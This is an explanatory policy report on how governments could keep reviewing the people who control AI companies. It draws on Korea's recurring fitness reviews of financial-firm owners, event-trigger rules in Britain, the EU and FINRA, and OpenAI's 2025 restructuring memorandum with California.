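# Periodic Recertification or Event Triggers: How Governments Could Keep Reviewing Who Controls AI Companies

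## Why would a government review a company's controller more than once?

In many industries, a regulator examines anyone who wants to buy a company and can block the sale. Banks, insurers, casinos, broadcasters and electricity utilities hold other people's money, a public licence, or equipment that a whole city depends on, so governments want to know who is in charge of them. Usually the regulator examines the buyer only once. The owner may then stay for thirty years, and most laws give little guidance on whether or when the regulator should look again. This question has some urgency for AI companies, because a small number of founders, boards and trusts decide how a very powerful technology gets built.

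A controller is a person or body that can make a company's main decisions through votes, board appointments or special rights. It is often a majority shareholder, but it can also be a founder with a small stake and many votes, or a trust that picks the directors. Under a change-in-control approval rule, anyone who wants to acquire control of a company must first get a regulator's consent. The regulator usually applies a fit-and-proper test, judging whether the person has the honesty, competence and finances to control or run a regulated firm.

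Suppose an investor wants to buy 30% of the voting shares of a small American bank. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone about to acquire 25% or more must first give the bank's federal regulator 60 days' notice. The regulator reviews her finances, experience and integrity, and can block the purchase. If it doesn't object, she can buy the shares and never has to apply again for that stake. The regulator continues to examine the bank and can remove her for serious misconduct, but she doesn't have to show at regular intervals that she is still fit to control it.

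### Control without a purchase

A government that reviews people only when they buy shares will miss changes of control that happen without a purchase. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Two founders, Ana and Ben, own 10 each, and outside investors own the other 80. The founders' shares carry ten votes each, and the investors' carry one. The company's charter, its founding document, converts a founder's shares to ordinary one-vote shares when he or she leaves. If Ben leaves, Ana's share of the votes rises from about 36% to about 53%, giving her a majority even though she has bought nothing.

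| Holder | Shares | Votes before | % of votes before | Votes after | % of votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 100 | 35.7% | 100 | 52.6% |
| Ben | 10 | 100 | 35.7% | 10 | 5.3% |
| Outside investors | 80 | 80 | 28.6% | 80 | 42.1% |
| Total | 100 | 280 | 100% | 190 | 100% |

Before, neither founder could win a vote alone. Now Ana can, though she has bought no shares and still owns 10% of the company. While Ben held his ten-vote shares, she would have needed about 17.3% of the company for a majority. Now that hers are the only ten-vote shares left, she needs just over one share in eleven, or about 9.1%. (If *x* is her fraction of all the shares, she has a majority when 10*x* exceeds 1 − *x*.) She would lose that majority if the company later sold just 11 new ordinary shares to investors, because the total would rise to 201 votes and her votes would again be less than half.

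A rule about people who "acquire" control by buying shares would miss these cases unless it was written to cover them. US bank regulators address a similar case by requiring an owner to notify them afterwards if the owner's percentage crosses a threshold because the bank bought back other people's shares.

SpaceX's insiders hold shares with ten votes each, according to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, and Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the general vote when the company listed in November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The balance of power between a board and its chief executive can also shift when no shares change hands. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from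 investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out.

A controller who keeps the same votes can also become a greater concern for the regulator, for example by running up debts or committing fraud in another business.

### Ways of looking again

Periodic recertification is re-approval of an existing controller on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Every five years, say, Ana would file fresh information on her finances, her record and her votes, and the regulator would have to examine it and decide whether to re-approve her. Both sides have to do this work even when nothing has changed, and the regulator needs enough staff to read the files properly. Under a presumption of renewal, approval continues unless the regulator proves a stated ground for ending it. Without that presumption, Ana has to make her case again each time, and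 she could lose her company because an official was not persuaded. The law must also set out what happens when a controller fails the review. One remedy is a share-disposal order, which forces an owner to sell some or all of a holding.

An event trigger is a listed event that obliges a company or controller to notify the regulator or seek approval. The company has to track its votes, board and charter, recognise a listed event when one happens, and report it. The regulator's hardest job is writing the list at the start, because an unlisted event triggers no review. If the list contains only purchases, Ben's departure goes unreported. If it includes any person's votes passing 50%, the company must report that departure straight away. Notifying the regulator is easy enough, but requiring its consent is awkward in a case like this one, since it cannot make Ben stay. It would have to freeze something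 else, perhaps Ana's votes above some level, while it decided.

Ad hoc reopening is a review that a regulator can start whenever it chooses, without a schedule or a listed event to trigger it. The company has nothing to do until the regulator notifies it. The regulator has to keep watching, since no filing will prompt it to act, and it should be able to explain why it chose this company and this moment. Because the power isn't limited to set dates or events, it can address problems that its drafters didn't foresee, but it is also the easiest of these powers to abuse.

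### AI law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known law or published proposal would have a regulator repeatedly vet the people who control AI companies. None seems to require even one review of AI controllers as such, though foreign buyers can face a national-security review, as they can when buying other sensitive American firms. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California requires the company to warn the state of certain changes, but it applies only to OpenAI.

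New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the statute that comes closest to requiring repeated review of who controls an AI company. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). One section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars these companies from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially. New York has thus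 already combined a schedule with event triggers, but it applies them to a disclosure form rather than to a review of the company's controller.

The form would not tell the office much about Ana. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, along with anyone who did so in the previous five years. Ana and Ben both own 10% before and after his exit, so the list of names stays the same. Unless the office also asks for voting percentages, which it can add to the form, the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing new to file. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Ana would then appear only if an "interest" in the company means votes rather than shares, which the section does not settle. Two founders with 35.7% of the votes each would not appear on either reading. Nobody has the power to find an owner unfit, so the office could do nothing about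 Ana even if it disliked what it read. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct a false statement, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

Other state laws are less closely related to reviewing who controls a company. California and Illinois, like New York, have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

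The debate in Washington has been about AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of models, and it contains nothing about owners. In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits.

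The company leaders' own proposals also focus on models. In July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would test frontier models before release, at first by invitation and later as a condition of sale in the US. It would encourage laboratories to vet their own "key personnel" rather than vetting them itself. FINRA also reviews owners, and a brokerage must apply for its approval when one person comes to own or control 25% or more of the firm. Hassabis's proposal adopts FINRA's testing and funding but not this review. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the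 White House was considering a body of this kind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a tougher regulator, a federal agency able from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Neither chief executive has proposed a test for the people in charge, perhaps because they would be subject to it.

Congress has not proposed one either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its definitions use corporate control to decide which affiliates' revenue and spending count towards the size thresholds. The bill is stricter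 about auditors. The government would license the organisations that assess the very largest developers, and an event trigger would require it to revoke a licence if a material change compromised the organisation's independence from the AI industry. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which could include New York's ownership filing requirement.

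This focus goes back some years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out options for government oversight that included licences for deploying, and potentially developing, frontier models.

The closest proposal to repeated review is an outline that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released on October 1. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a public charter, meaning a government licence to do business, like a national bank's, rather than the founding document a company files with its state. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would approve the rest, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify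 safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company could lose its charter for the worst conduct, as Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* notes. The proposal would periodically recertify the company, but its reported terms include no fitness test for whoever holds the votes, though they do fill some board seats and restrict cross-ownership. Ten years is also a long time in an industry where a chief executive can be removed and reinstated within a week. Jayapal has not yet introduced the proposal as a bill, but it may get a hearing because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The bill under active consideration is the FRONTIER Act, and the changes to it described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern state law, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build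 their successors.

### The case for and against

The best argument for repeated review is that a rule covering only purchases would never reach most of the people who control AI companies. Founders start their companies rather than buy them, and they are already in charge by the time anyone thinks of regulating the industry, so a government that vets only newcomers exempts them permanently. Their control can then strengthen without a transaction, as Ana's did, while the technology they control becomes far more powerful. The ordinary checks may be weak as well. Whitehead observes that SpaceX planned to use exemptions that let a "controlled company" do without an independent board or compensation committee, and she argues that individual judgment should not be the last line of defence for such a technology. She adds that public pension funds have lobbied for clauses limiting how long unequal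 voting rights last, which is a private version of the same idea, though a regulator's review would not depend on founders agreeing to it.

However, it is not clear that regulators can spot a dangerous controller in advance, and the power to try is itself dangerous. Whitehead concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Regulators also leave powers unused. Kahn cites a finding by the consultancy SLCG that FINRA, in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", applied the label to none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. If the worry is a model that helps someone build a weapon, testing the model is the more direct remedy. Political pressure is another risk. The Center for American Progress wants any government attempt to restrict an AI model to come with mandatory disclosure,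 access to the courts and even congressional overrides, and a power over the people in charge would seem to need at least as much. Governments already put pressure on these companies without such a power. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on November 12, 2026, over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors, as Lau and colleagues recount. Nvidia's directors had no legal duty to listen, but a controller whose approval was coming up for renewal would find it much harder to refuse.

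## How does periodic recertification work where owners already face it?

South Korea re-examines the owners of its financial companies on a fixed schedule. Owners have fought the rules up to the Supreme Court, and legislators have begun to amend them. The practice grew out of trouble at savings banks, small lenders that take deposits and lend mainly to households and smaller businesses. Before 2010, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the national regulator, examined a savings bank's large shareholders only when they bought in, much as American regulators treat the bank investor in the earlier example. Some owners went on to break the law and weaken their banks, so the legislature required owners to stay fit for as long as they kept control (Supreme Court of Korea, 2025). That duty took effect on September 23, 2010.

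In August 2016 a second law extended periodic review to insurers, securities firms, credit card companies and asset managers. Banks already had their own version. *New Legislation Will Mandate Strengthened Corporate Governance Standards on Financial Companies* (2016), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, predicted "substantial confusion and burden" for companies new to the tests.

Owners do not have to apply for anything. It is up to the FSC to find that an owner has failed a listed requirement, so Korea's version of periodic recertification has something close to a presumption of renewal. The two laws differ mainly in what the FSC can do to an owner who fails.

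### Article 32, step by step

Article 32 of Korea's *Act on Corporate Governance of Financial Companies* (2015), in the bilingual text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), sets out the review for insurers and other non-banks. The Act leaves many of the details to a decree. Those given here come from the government's 2016 draft of the decree, as reproduced by KPMG, and the final version may differ in places.

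The FSC first has to identify the person to review. It starts with the firm's largest shareholder, counting the shares of relatives and close associates together. If that shareholder is a company, the FSC looks for that company's largest shareholder, and repeats this step until it reaches a person. For example, if a holding company owns 40% of an insurer, a construction firm is the holding company's largest shareholder, and Ms Kim is the construction firm's largest shareholder, the FSC reviews Ms Kim. In some Korean business groups, companies own one another's shares in a loop, so this search would never end. In those cases, under the draft, the FSC reviews the person whom competition law treats as the head of the group.

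This makes it hard to hide behind a chain of companies. But the law identifies the largest shareholder by counting voting shares, regardless of how many votes each share carries. If an outside fund owned 11 shares in Ana's company, the FSC would trace ownership through the fund and never examine Ana, even though her 10 shares carry a majority of the votes.

The draft sets the interval between reviews at two years. The FSC can also review an owner early if the firm reports a problem or if there are signs of illegal dealing between the owner and the firm. Korea therefore combines a schedule, an event trigger and a limited form of ad hoc reopening in one article. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms on the FSC's behalf, carries out most of the review work. The firm and its owner have ten days to answer a request for documents.

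The test mostly checks the owner's record. Under the draft, she fails if a court has fined her or given her a heavier sentence in the past five years for breaking the financial laws, the competition law or the law against tax evasion. She also fails if she is bankrupt, if a financial firm she controlled lost its licence or was declared insolvent, or if she shares the blame for a company that entered bankruptcy proceedings in the past five years. Serious defaults on her debts count too. A prison sentence for an unrelated crime such as assault does not count, although it would disqualify an executive of the same firm. The FSC can overlook breaches that are minor or that pose no threat to the sound running of the business.

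This is much narrower than the usual fit-and-proper test. A reckless or incompetent owner passes unless a court or regulator has put the problem on record. But it also stops an official from failing an owner just because he dislikes her.

A firm that learns that its owner no longer qualifies must tell the FSC without delay. The draft allows two business days, and the firm must explain which requirement the owner fails, whether she could meet it again, and what dealings the firm has with her. Managers must therefore report the person who can have them replaced. The draft's standard fine for failing to report or filing a false report is 50 million won (tens of thousands of dollars), which seems unlikely to worry an insurer's managers more than the risk of being replaced.

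If the owner fails the review, the FSC can give her up to six months to fix the problem. It can order her to meet the requirement again, restrict her dealings with the firm, or, under the draft, have the failure published on the firm's website. It can also bar her from voting part of her holding for up to five years if she has received a final prison sentence of at least a year under the listed laws, or on a few other grounds, such as having owned a failed financial firm. A suspended sentence does not count, because the Korean text specifies one actually to be served. To impose the ban, the FSC must also conclude that the violation is serious enough to endanger the firm's soundness and the financial order.

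The official English translation is misleading about which shares the bar covers. In it, the owner loses her vote on "at least 10/100" of the company's voting shares, which suggests that the FSC must bar her from voting a block of 10% or more. The Korean wording, which the Supreme Court of Korea (2018) repeated, covers the part of her holding at or above 10% of all the company's voting shares. If a company has 1,000 voting shares and the owner holds 300, she keeps her votes on 99 and loses them on 201. Practice under the savings bank law, which uses nearly the same phrase, supports this reading. The FSC ordered an owner with 30.5% to sell down below 10%, and an owner with 100% to sell at least 90%.

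The bar applies to the shares of the person under review, or of the company through which she holds the firm. The article does not stop her relatives or other friendly shareholders from voting, even though the FSC counts their shares when it identifies the largest shareholder.

Because so much depends on the sentence, Article 32 requires criminal courts to try and sentence the listed offences separately from any others. In the 2018 case, prosecutors argued that a court should have separated the charges against a man convicted of tax evasion and a property registration offence. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the rule protects the review system and applies only to defendants who are subject to review.

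### Forced sales at savings banks

Under Article 32, the FSC cannot make an unfit owner sell. Article 31 of the same Act allows share-disposal orders, but only for shares acquired without approval. The Mutual Savings Banks Act is much harsher. When the FSC orders a savings bank owner to meet the requirements again, she immediately loses her votes on shares at or above the 10% line. If she doesn't comply, the FSC can order her to sell those shares and fine her repeatedly until she sells.

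| | Insurers and other non-banks | Savings banks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record that fails the test | Any fine or worse in the past five years under the listed laws (draft decree) | A fine of 10 million won or more in the past five years under the listed laws |
| Votes at or above the 10% line | Lost only if the FSC orders it, in serious cases, for up to five years | Lost once the FSC orders the owner to meet the requirements |
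| Share-disposal order | Only for shares acquired without approval | Yes, if the owner does not comply |
| Repeated fines until the owner sells | No | Yes |

An order to meet the requirements again makes sense when an owner has a debt she can pay off. She can't undo a criminal conviction, so in that case the order is in effect a notice that a forced sale may follow.

### Lee Ho-jin and Koryo Savings Bank

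Lee Ho-jin, a former chairman of the Taekwang business group, is the largest shareholder of Koryo (or Goryeo) Savings Bank, with 30.5%. The Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence against him for embezzlement, and he also received a suspended six-month sentence and a fine of 600 million won for tax evasion. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) ordered him to meet the fitness requirements and, when he did not, to sell his holding above 10%. Kwangho Lee's article *Financial Services Commission Orders Former Taekwang Chairman Lee Hojin to Dispose of…* reports that he sued to cancel the order and that the court refused to suspend it while the case was pending.

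The sale may not have ended Lee's influence. His nephew held 23.2% and would have become the largest shareholder. Two Taekwang companies that the article describes as Lee's own held another 20.2% each. Those two stakes, plus the just under 10% he could keep, would still have given him about half the bank.

The FSC never got that far. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Lee because he had committed most of the offences before the duty to stay fit began in September 2010, according to Park's April 2026 article on the backlash against the rules, *저축은행 M&A 매물 쌓이는데…대주주 적격성 규제 '역풍' 논란*. The order fell after years in court, and nobody had decided whether a convicted embezzler should control a bank.

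Lee still held his 30.5% in August 2026, according to Bizhankook's *Taekwang's Yegaram and Korea Savings Bank lose second trial in credit information fine lawsuit*. The lawsuit concerned fines of about 2 billion won on Koryo and a sister bank for passing customers' credit information to other Taekwang companies without consent. On November 9, 2026, Lee denied all of the new embezzlement and breach of trust charges against him in court, according to Edaily's *'회삿돈 횡령·배임 혐의' 이호진, 1심 첫 재판서 혐의 전면 부인* (2026). A conviction could reopen the question of his fitness, but only once it is final.

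### Yoo Joon-won and the Sangsangin savings banks

The FSC had a stronger case against Yoo Joon-won, because his breaches came well after 2010 and the regulators had found them themselves. Yoo is chief executive and largest shareholder of the financial group Sangsangin, with a 22.67% stake in 2025. The group wholly owns two savings banks, Sangsangin and Sangsangin Plus. Between January 2015 and February 2019, the Sangsangin savings bank exceeded the legal limits on lending to single borrowers by 38.17 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court: Disciplinary Action Against Sangsanin CEO Yoo Jun-won for "Illegal Loans" Is Justified*. The FSC also found that the group had held sham auctions so that a major shareholder could buy convertible bonds cheaply. In December 2019 it fined the bank 1.5 billion won and suspended Yoo from his duties for three months.

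The suspension made Yoo unfit as an owner. He challenged it, and in early 2020 a court put it on hold until the case was over, which also postponed the question of his ownership, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sangsangin's Counterattack*. Yoo lost at all three court levels, the last on May 18, 2023. That August, the FSC ordered him and the company to meet the requirements, and in October it ordered them to sell at least 90% of both banks by April 4, 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission's Administrative Lawsuit on 'Savings Bank Sale' Order*.

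Sangsangin sued again, lost at first instance in December 2024, and appealed in January. In February 2025 it won a partial suspension from the Seoul High Court, which put the disposal order on hold until 30 days after the appeal verdict. The first appeal hearing was set for November 2025, two years after the order, according to Bizhankook's *'Sell 90% Stake' vs. 'Unjust Disposal'*. In the criminal case over the loans, a court sentenced Yoo in February 2025 to four years in prison and a fine of about 18.6 billion won. It acquitted him of breach of trust and of manipulating Sangsangin's own share price, and he appealed the sentence.

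Many people in the industry thought the lawsuits were meant to delay matters until the banks could be sold. Talks to sell Sangsangin Savings Bank, the larger problem of the two, to Woori Financial Group had failed in 2023, reportedly because of the bank's property loans and the price. Talks with OK Financial Group failed in July 2025, and the KBI group signed a contract to buy the bank that October. In April 2026, more than eleven years after the first unlawful loans, regulators were still reviewing that purchase, and Sangsangin Plus had no buyer.

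The order also affects shareholders who did nothing wrong. Shareholders other than Yoo own more than three quarters of Sangsangin, which has to sell its banks in a bad market.

### Where the years go

In a third dispute, much of the delay was outside the regulator's control. Kangwon, a maker of ready-mixed concrete, owns 36.66% of Incheon Savings Bank. It took part in price-fixing eight times between May 2009 and January 2016, and a fine of 45 million won became final in February 2021. The FSC ordered it to sell the part of its stake above 10%.

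| | Sangsangin | Kangwon |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | January 2015 to February 2019 | May 2009 to January 2016 |
| Final judgment | May 2023 | February 2021 |
| Order to meet the requirements | August 2023 | December 2022 |
| Share-disposal order | October 2023 | February 2023 |
| Last offence to final judgment | 4 years 3 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Final judgment to disposal order | 5 months | 2 years |
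| Position in April 2026 | One bank under contract, the other without a buyer | Court cancelled the order |

Reviewing owners more often would only have shortened the gap between judgment and order. A review the day after the judgment might have cut about two years from the ten between Kangwon's last offence and the end of its case. For Sangsangin, it would have cut a few months. In both cases, proving the offence and then defending the order in court took the longest. Scheduled reviews also had little to discover, since Kangwon's conviction was on the court record and the FSC had imposed Yoo's suspension itself.

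The first court to hear the case held that Kangwon was unfit but that forcing it to sell was too harsh. The appeal court upheld both orders. In August 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling, and on April 17, 2026, the Seoul High Court cancelled both orders.

The reason was again the start date. Two of the eight episodes took place before the duty to stay fit began, and the criminal court had imposed a single fine for all eight. The appeal court reasoned that the other six would surely have earned a fine above the 10 million won threshold on their own. The Supreme Court accepted that this approach might produce sensible results, but the decree's test is the sentence a criminal court actually imposed, and no court had sentenced those six separately. Because owners who fail can lose their votes and their shares, the judges read the rule strictly and left any absurd results for the legislature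 to fix. Article 32's rule on separate trials would not have helped, because it separates offences by the law broken, not by date.

In *대주주적격성 유지의무의 위반 여부는 형사재판에서 선고된 형을 기준으로 판단해야 하고* (2025), lawyers at Shin & Kim, who joined Kangwon's side for the Supreme Court appeal, expect the ruling to make disposal orders very difficult wherever a sentence includes offences from before the duty existed. In a separate commentary, *대법원 2025. 8. 14. 선고 2025두33025 판결*, the firm concedes that the appeal court's guess was quite reasonable and that letting such an owner pass may defeat the purpose of the law. The problem should fade in Korea as offences from before 2010 recede. But any country that starts reviewing existing owners will face it too, and lawmakers who judge owners by their sentences need to decide from the start how to treat misconduct from both before and after the law takes effect.

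### Complaints from both sides

Owners and their advisers think the savings bank rules go too far. Park quotes a lawyer who argues that taking away votes is enough, and that ordering a sale for conduct with no bearing on the bank goes beyond the system's purpose. The first court in Kangwon's case similarly found that fixing the price of concrete had nothing to do with unlawful lending or favours to shareholders, and that there was little sign it had affected the bank. Under the law, the FSC "may" order a sale but doesn't have to, so it could have stopped at the voting limit.

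Other critics think too many owners escape review. At a National Assembly forum in September 2024, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *"Criminals Also Trying to Control Banks"... Major Shareholder Eligibility Review Under Scrutiny*, they mainly criticized a special rule for financial holding companies, the parent companies of Korea's big banking groups. A holding company buying a subsidiary can skip the ordinary test for large shareholders and has to meet only four conditions, on its business plan, finances, funding and effect on competition. Kim Deuk-ui, of the campaign group Financial Justice Solidarity, pointed out that Shinhan Financial Group had acquired the insurer Orange Life this way while Shinhan's chairman was under indictment.

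Speakers also complained that the criteria were opaque. Toss Bank failed its preliminary licence review in May 2019 because of doubts about its controlling shareholder's funding, but later passed. According to Jo Hye-kyung of the Financial Economy Research Institute, officials cited the applicant's strong will to innovate and did not say whether the funding problem had been fixed. Internet-only banks including K-Bank and Kakao's drew similar criticism. Most of these examples concern the decision to let an owner in, so they are weaker evidence about periodic reviews, though they suggest that a regulator who relaxes the entry test may also relax later ones.

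The government has since both loosened and tightened these reviews. On December 16, 2025, the cabinet exempted financial holding companies from periodic review as owners of savings banks, with effect from December 23. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Holding Companies Owning Savings Banks to Be Exempt from Regular Major Shareholder Eligibility Reviews*, the FSC reasoned that these companies already face controls under their own law and that the Banking Act exempts them too. An official added that the change would encourage them to buy savings banks. With so many savings banks up for sale, the FSC probably cared more about finding buyers than about reviewing them repeatedly, and it evidently thought buyers would value the exemption.

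Five weeks later Kim Seung-won, a Democratic Party legislator, proposed closing the gap in the rules for non-banks. At present the FSC cannot force an owner who ignores a voting bar to sell, and if he has also resigned as an executive, it has few ways left to penalize him. Under the bill, described in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Seungwon Proposes Bill to Compel Disqualified Major Shareholders of Financial Firms…*, the FSC could order such an owner to sell shares within a period of up to six months. The bill is still gentler than the savings bank rule, because an owner who obeyed the bar for five years could keep all his shares.

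In February 2026 the FSC promised stricter examinations of savings banks' largest shareholders and limits on how much of a big savings bank anyone may own. The plan in FSC (2026) would cap an owner's stake at 50% once a bank had assets of 20 trillion won, 34% at 30 trillion and 15% at 40 trillion. Regulators can apply a cap like this without judging the owner's character or waiting for a criminal conviction, so it avoids most of the delays in the cases above, but it treats good and bad owners alike.

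It is unclear how many owners fail the reviews, because the FSC does not seem to publish how many it holds or how they turn out. The critics at the 2024 forum argued from individual cases. Three lawsuits are a poor guide, since an owner who passes, or who fails and sells quietly, does not go to court. Park quotes an investment banker who understands that quite a few savings banks have been put up for sale because their owners did not meet the requirements. If so, the rules have pushed out more owners than the lawsuits suggest.

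## How do event triggers work, and what does OpenAI's agreement show?

Korea backs up its scheduled reviews by requiring insurers to report unfit owners. Other laws have no scheduled reviews and rely only on reported events.

### Five kinds of event

The most familiar event trigger is a purchase that takes an owner past a set percentage. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who decides to acquire 10% of the shares or votes in a bank or insurer must notify the regulator first, and again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. An investor can therefore move from 12% to 19% without filing, but needs a new assessment to move from 19% to 21%. The regulator has 60 working days to decide after receiving a complete notice, with a pause if it needs more information. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the purchase as approved.

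FINRA's Rule 1017, the 25% rule for brokerages, requires the firm, not the buyer, to apply at least 30 days before a deal that would cross the threshold. The firm can close the deal while FINRA is still deciding, though FINRA can restrict its business in the meantime. If FINRA refuses and the firm's appeals fail, the firm has 60 days to unwind the deal, apply again or withdraw from the industry.

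A shift in votes is harder to write a rule for, because the person who gains may have done nothing. The EU's Transparency Directive of 2004 requires shareholders of companies listed on regulated markets to report when their percentage of the votes crosses one of several thresholds between 5% and 75%. They must report even if the cause is a change in other people's voting rights. If Ana's company were listed in the EU, she would have four trading days to report that Ben's departure had given her a majority. But the rule exists to inform investors, and no official would ask whether she was fit to hold it.

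Board changes are a third kind of event. A British bank needs regulators' approval before appointing a chair or chief executive, but when one leaves, the bank notifies regulators afterwards. The difference makes sense because regulators can't make someone stay in a job. Under a similar rule, officials would have had no say when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but they would have had a say over his replacement.

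Some regulators also control changes to a company's founding document. A charity in England or Wales that is set up as a company needs the Charity Commission's written consent before it changes its purposes. Without that consent the amendment has no legal effect, so the Commission doesn't have to undo it.

The last kind of event is new information about a person. The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses the directors of the euro area's largest banks when they are appointed. Under Article 94 of its 2014 framework regulation, a bank must report without delay any new fact that could affect that assessment, such as a criminal charge. The ECB can then reassess the director and can remove her. The rule covers people who run banks, not those who own them, but governments could easily write the same duty for a controller. However, the person best placed to know the fact often has the strongest reason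 to hide it.

### Notice and approval

These rules also differ in when the regulator learns of an event and what it can do about it. Some require notice beforehand, which gives the regulator time to prepare but no right to refuse. Others require the regulator's approval before the event can go ahead. Others require notice afterwards, when the regulator can only respond to what has already happened.

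Under British law, an investor buying past 10% needs approval, while an owner selling down below 10% only has to give notice first. Notice afterwards is the norm where waiting would be impossible or pointless, as with a fraud or a founder's death. American electricity sellers likewise report certain changes in their status to the federal energy regulator after they happen.

The American bank investor from the first section files a "notice", but that word can be misleading, because the regulator can block her purchase and the rule is therefore one of approval. A more useful way to classify these rules is by what happens if the regulator does nothing and what happens if it objects. In Britain, a purchase goes ahead if the regulator does nothing and stops if it objects. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the transaction can go ahead in both cases unless a judge stops it.

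### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its commercial business grew inside a subsidiary that the nonprofit managed. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pushed back, and OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 the two states agreed not to object to the new version.

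The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. It also held about 26% of the company at the time, worth roughly $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The Class N shares give the Foundation control of OpenAI, although investors and employees own almost three-quarters of the company.

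The other shareholders' one counterweight is that they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics including a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy organisations. The Foundation cannot block a removal alone, because that would take more than a third of the votes. But if it voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to be in favour (66.7 ÷ 74).

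The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

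The structure's weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors means very little if they are loyal mainly to the company. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role", but that its value would depend on who sat on it. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted the state to move OpenAI's assets to an independent charity. The coalition cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. An independent controller would have left the state with less to monitor, but California let the boards mostly overlap and asked for notice.

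### What the memorandum requires

The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025. Clause 19 is the event trigger. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four events:

- a change of control of the company;
- any change to the mission in the company's charter;
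- any charter amendment that would remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares in another way;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The list mostly concerns the Foundation's control of the company. It gives no percentage threshold and does not define "change of control", so it is unclear whether a large purchase of ordinary shares would count. The headquarters item has little to do with who controls the company, but it protects the jobs and tax revenue that the memorandum mentions elsewhere, and probably also the state's legal authority over the company.

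Only events that need the Foundation's consent start the clock, so the other shareholders could remove a third of the company's directors without triggering a notice. More seriously, the list doesn't cover a change in the Foundation's own board. The Foundation had 11 directors in the autumn of 2026, so six new directors could form a majority and take over the body that controls OpenAI without any Class N shares changing hands. A lawyer could argue that this amounts to a change of control of the company, but the text doesn't clearly support that reading.

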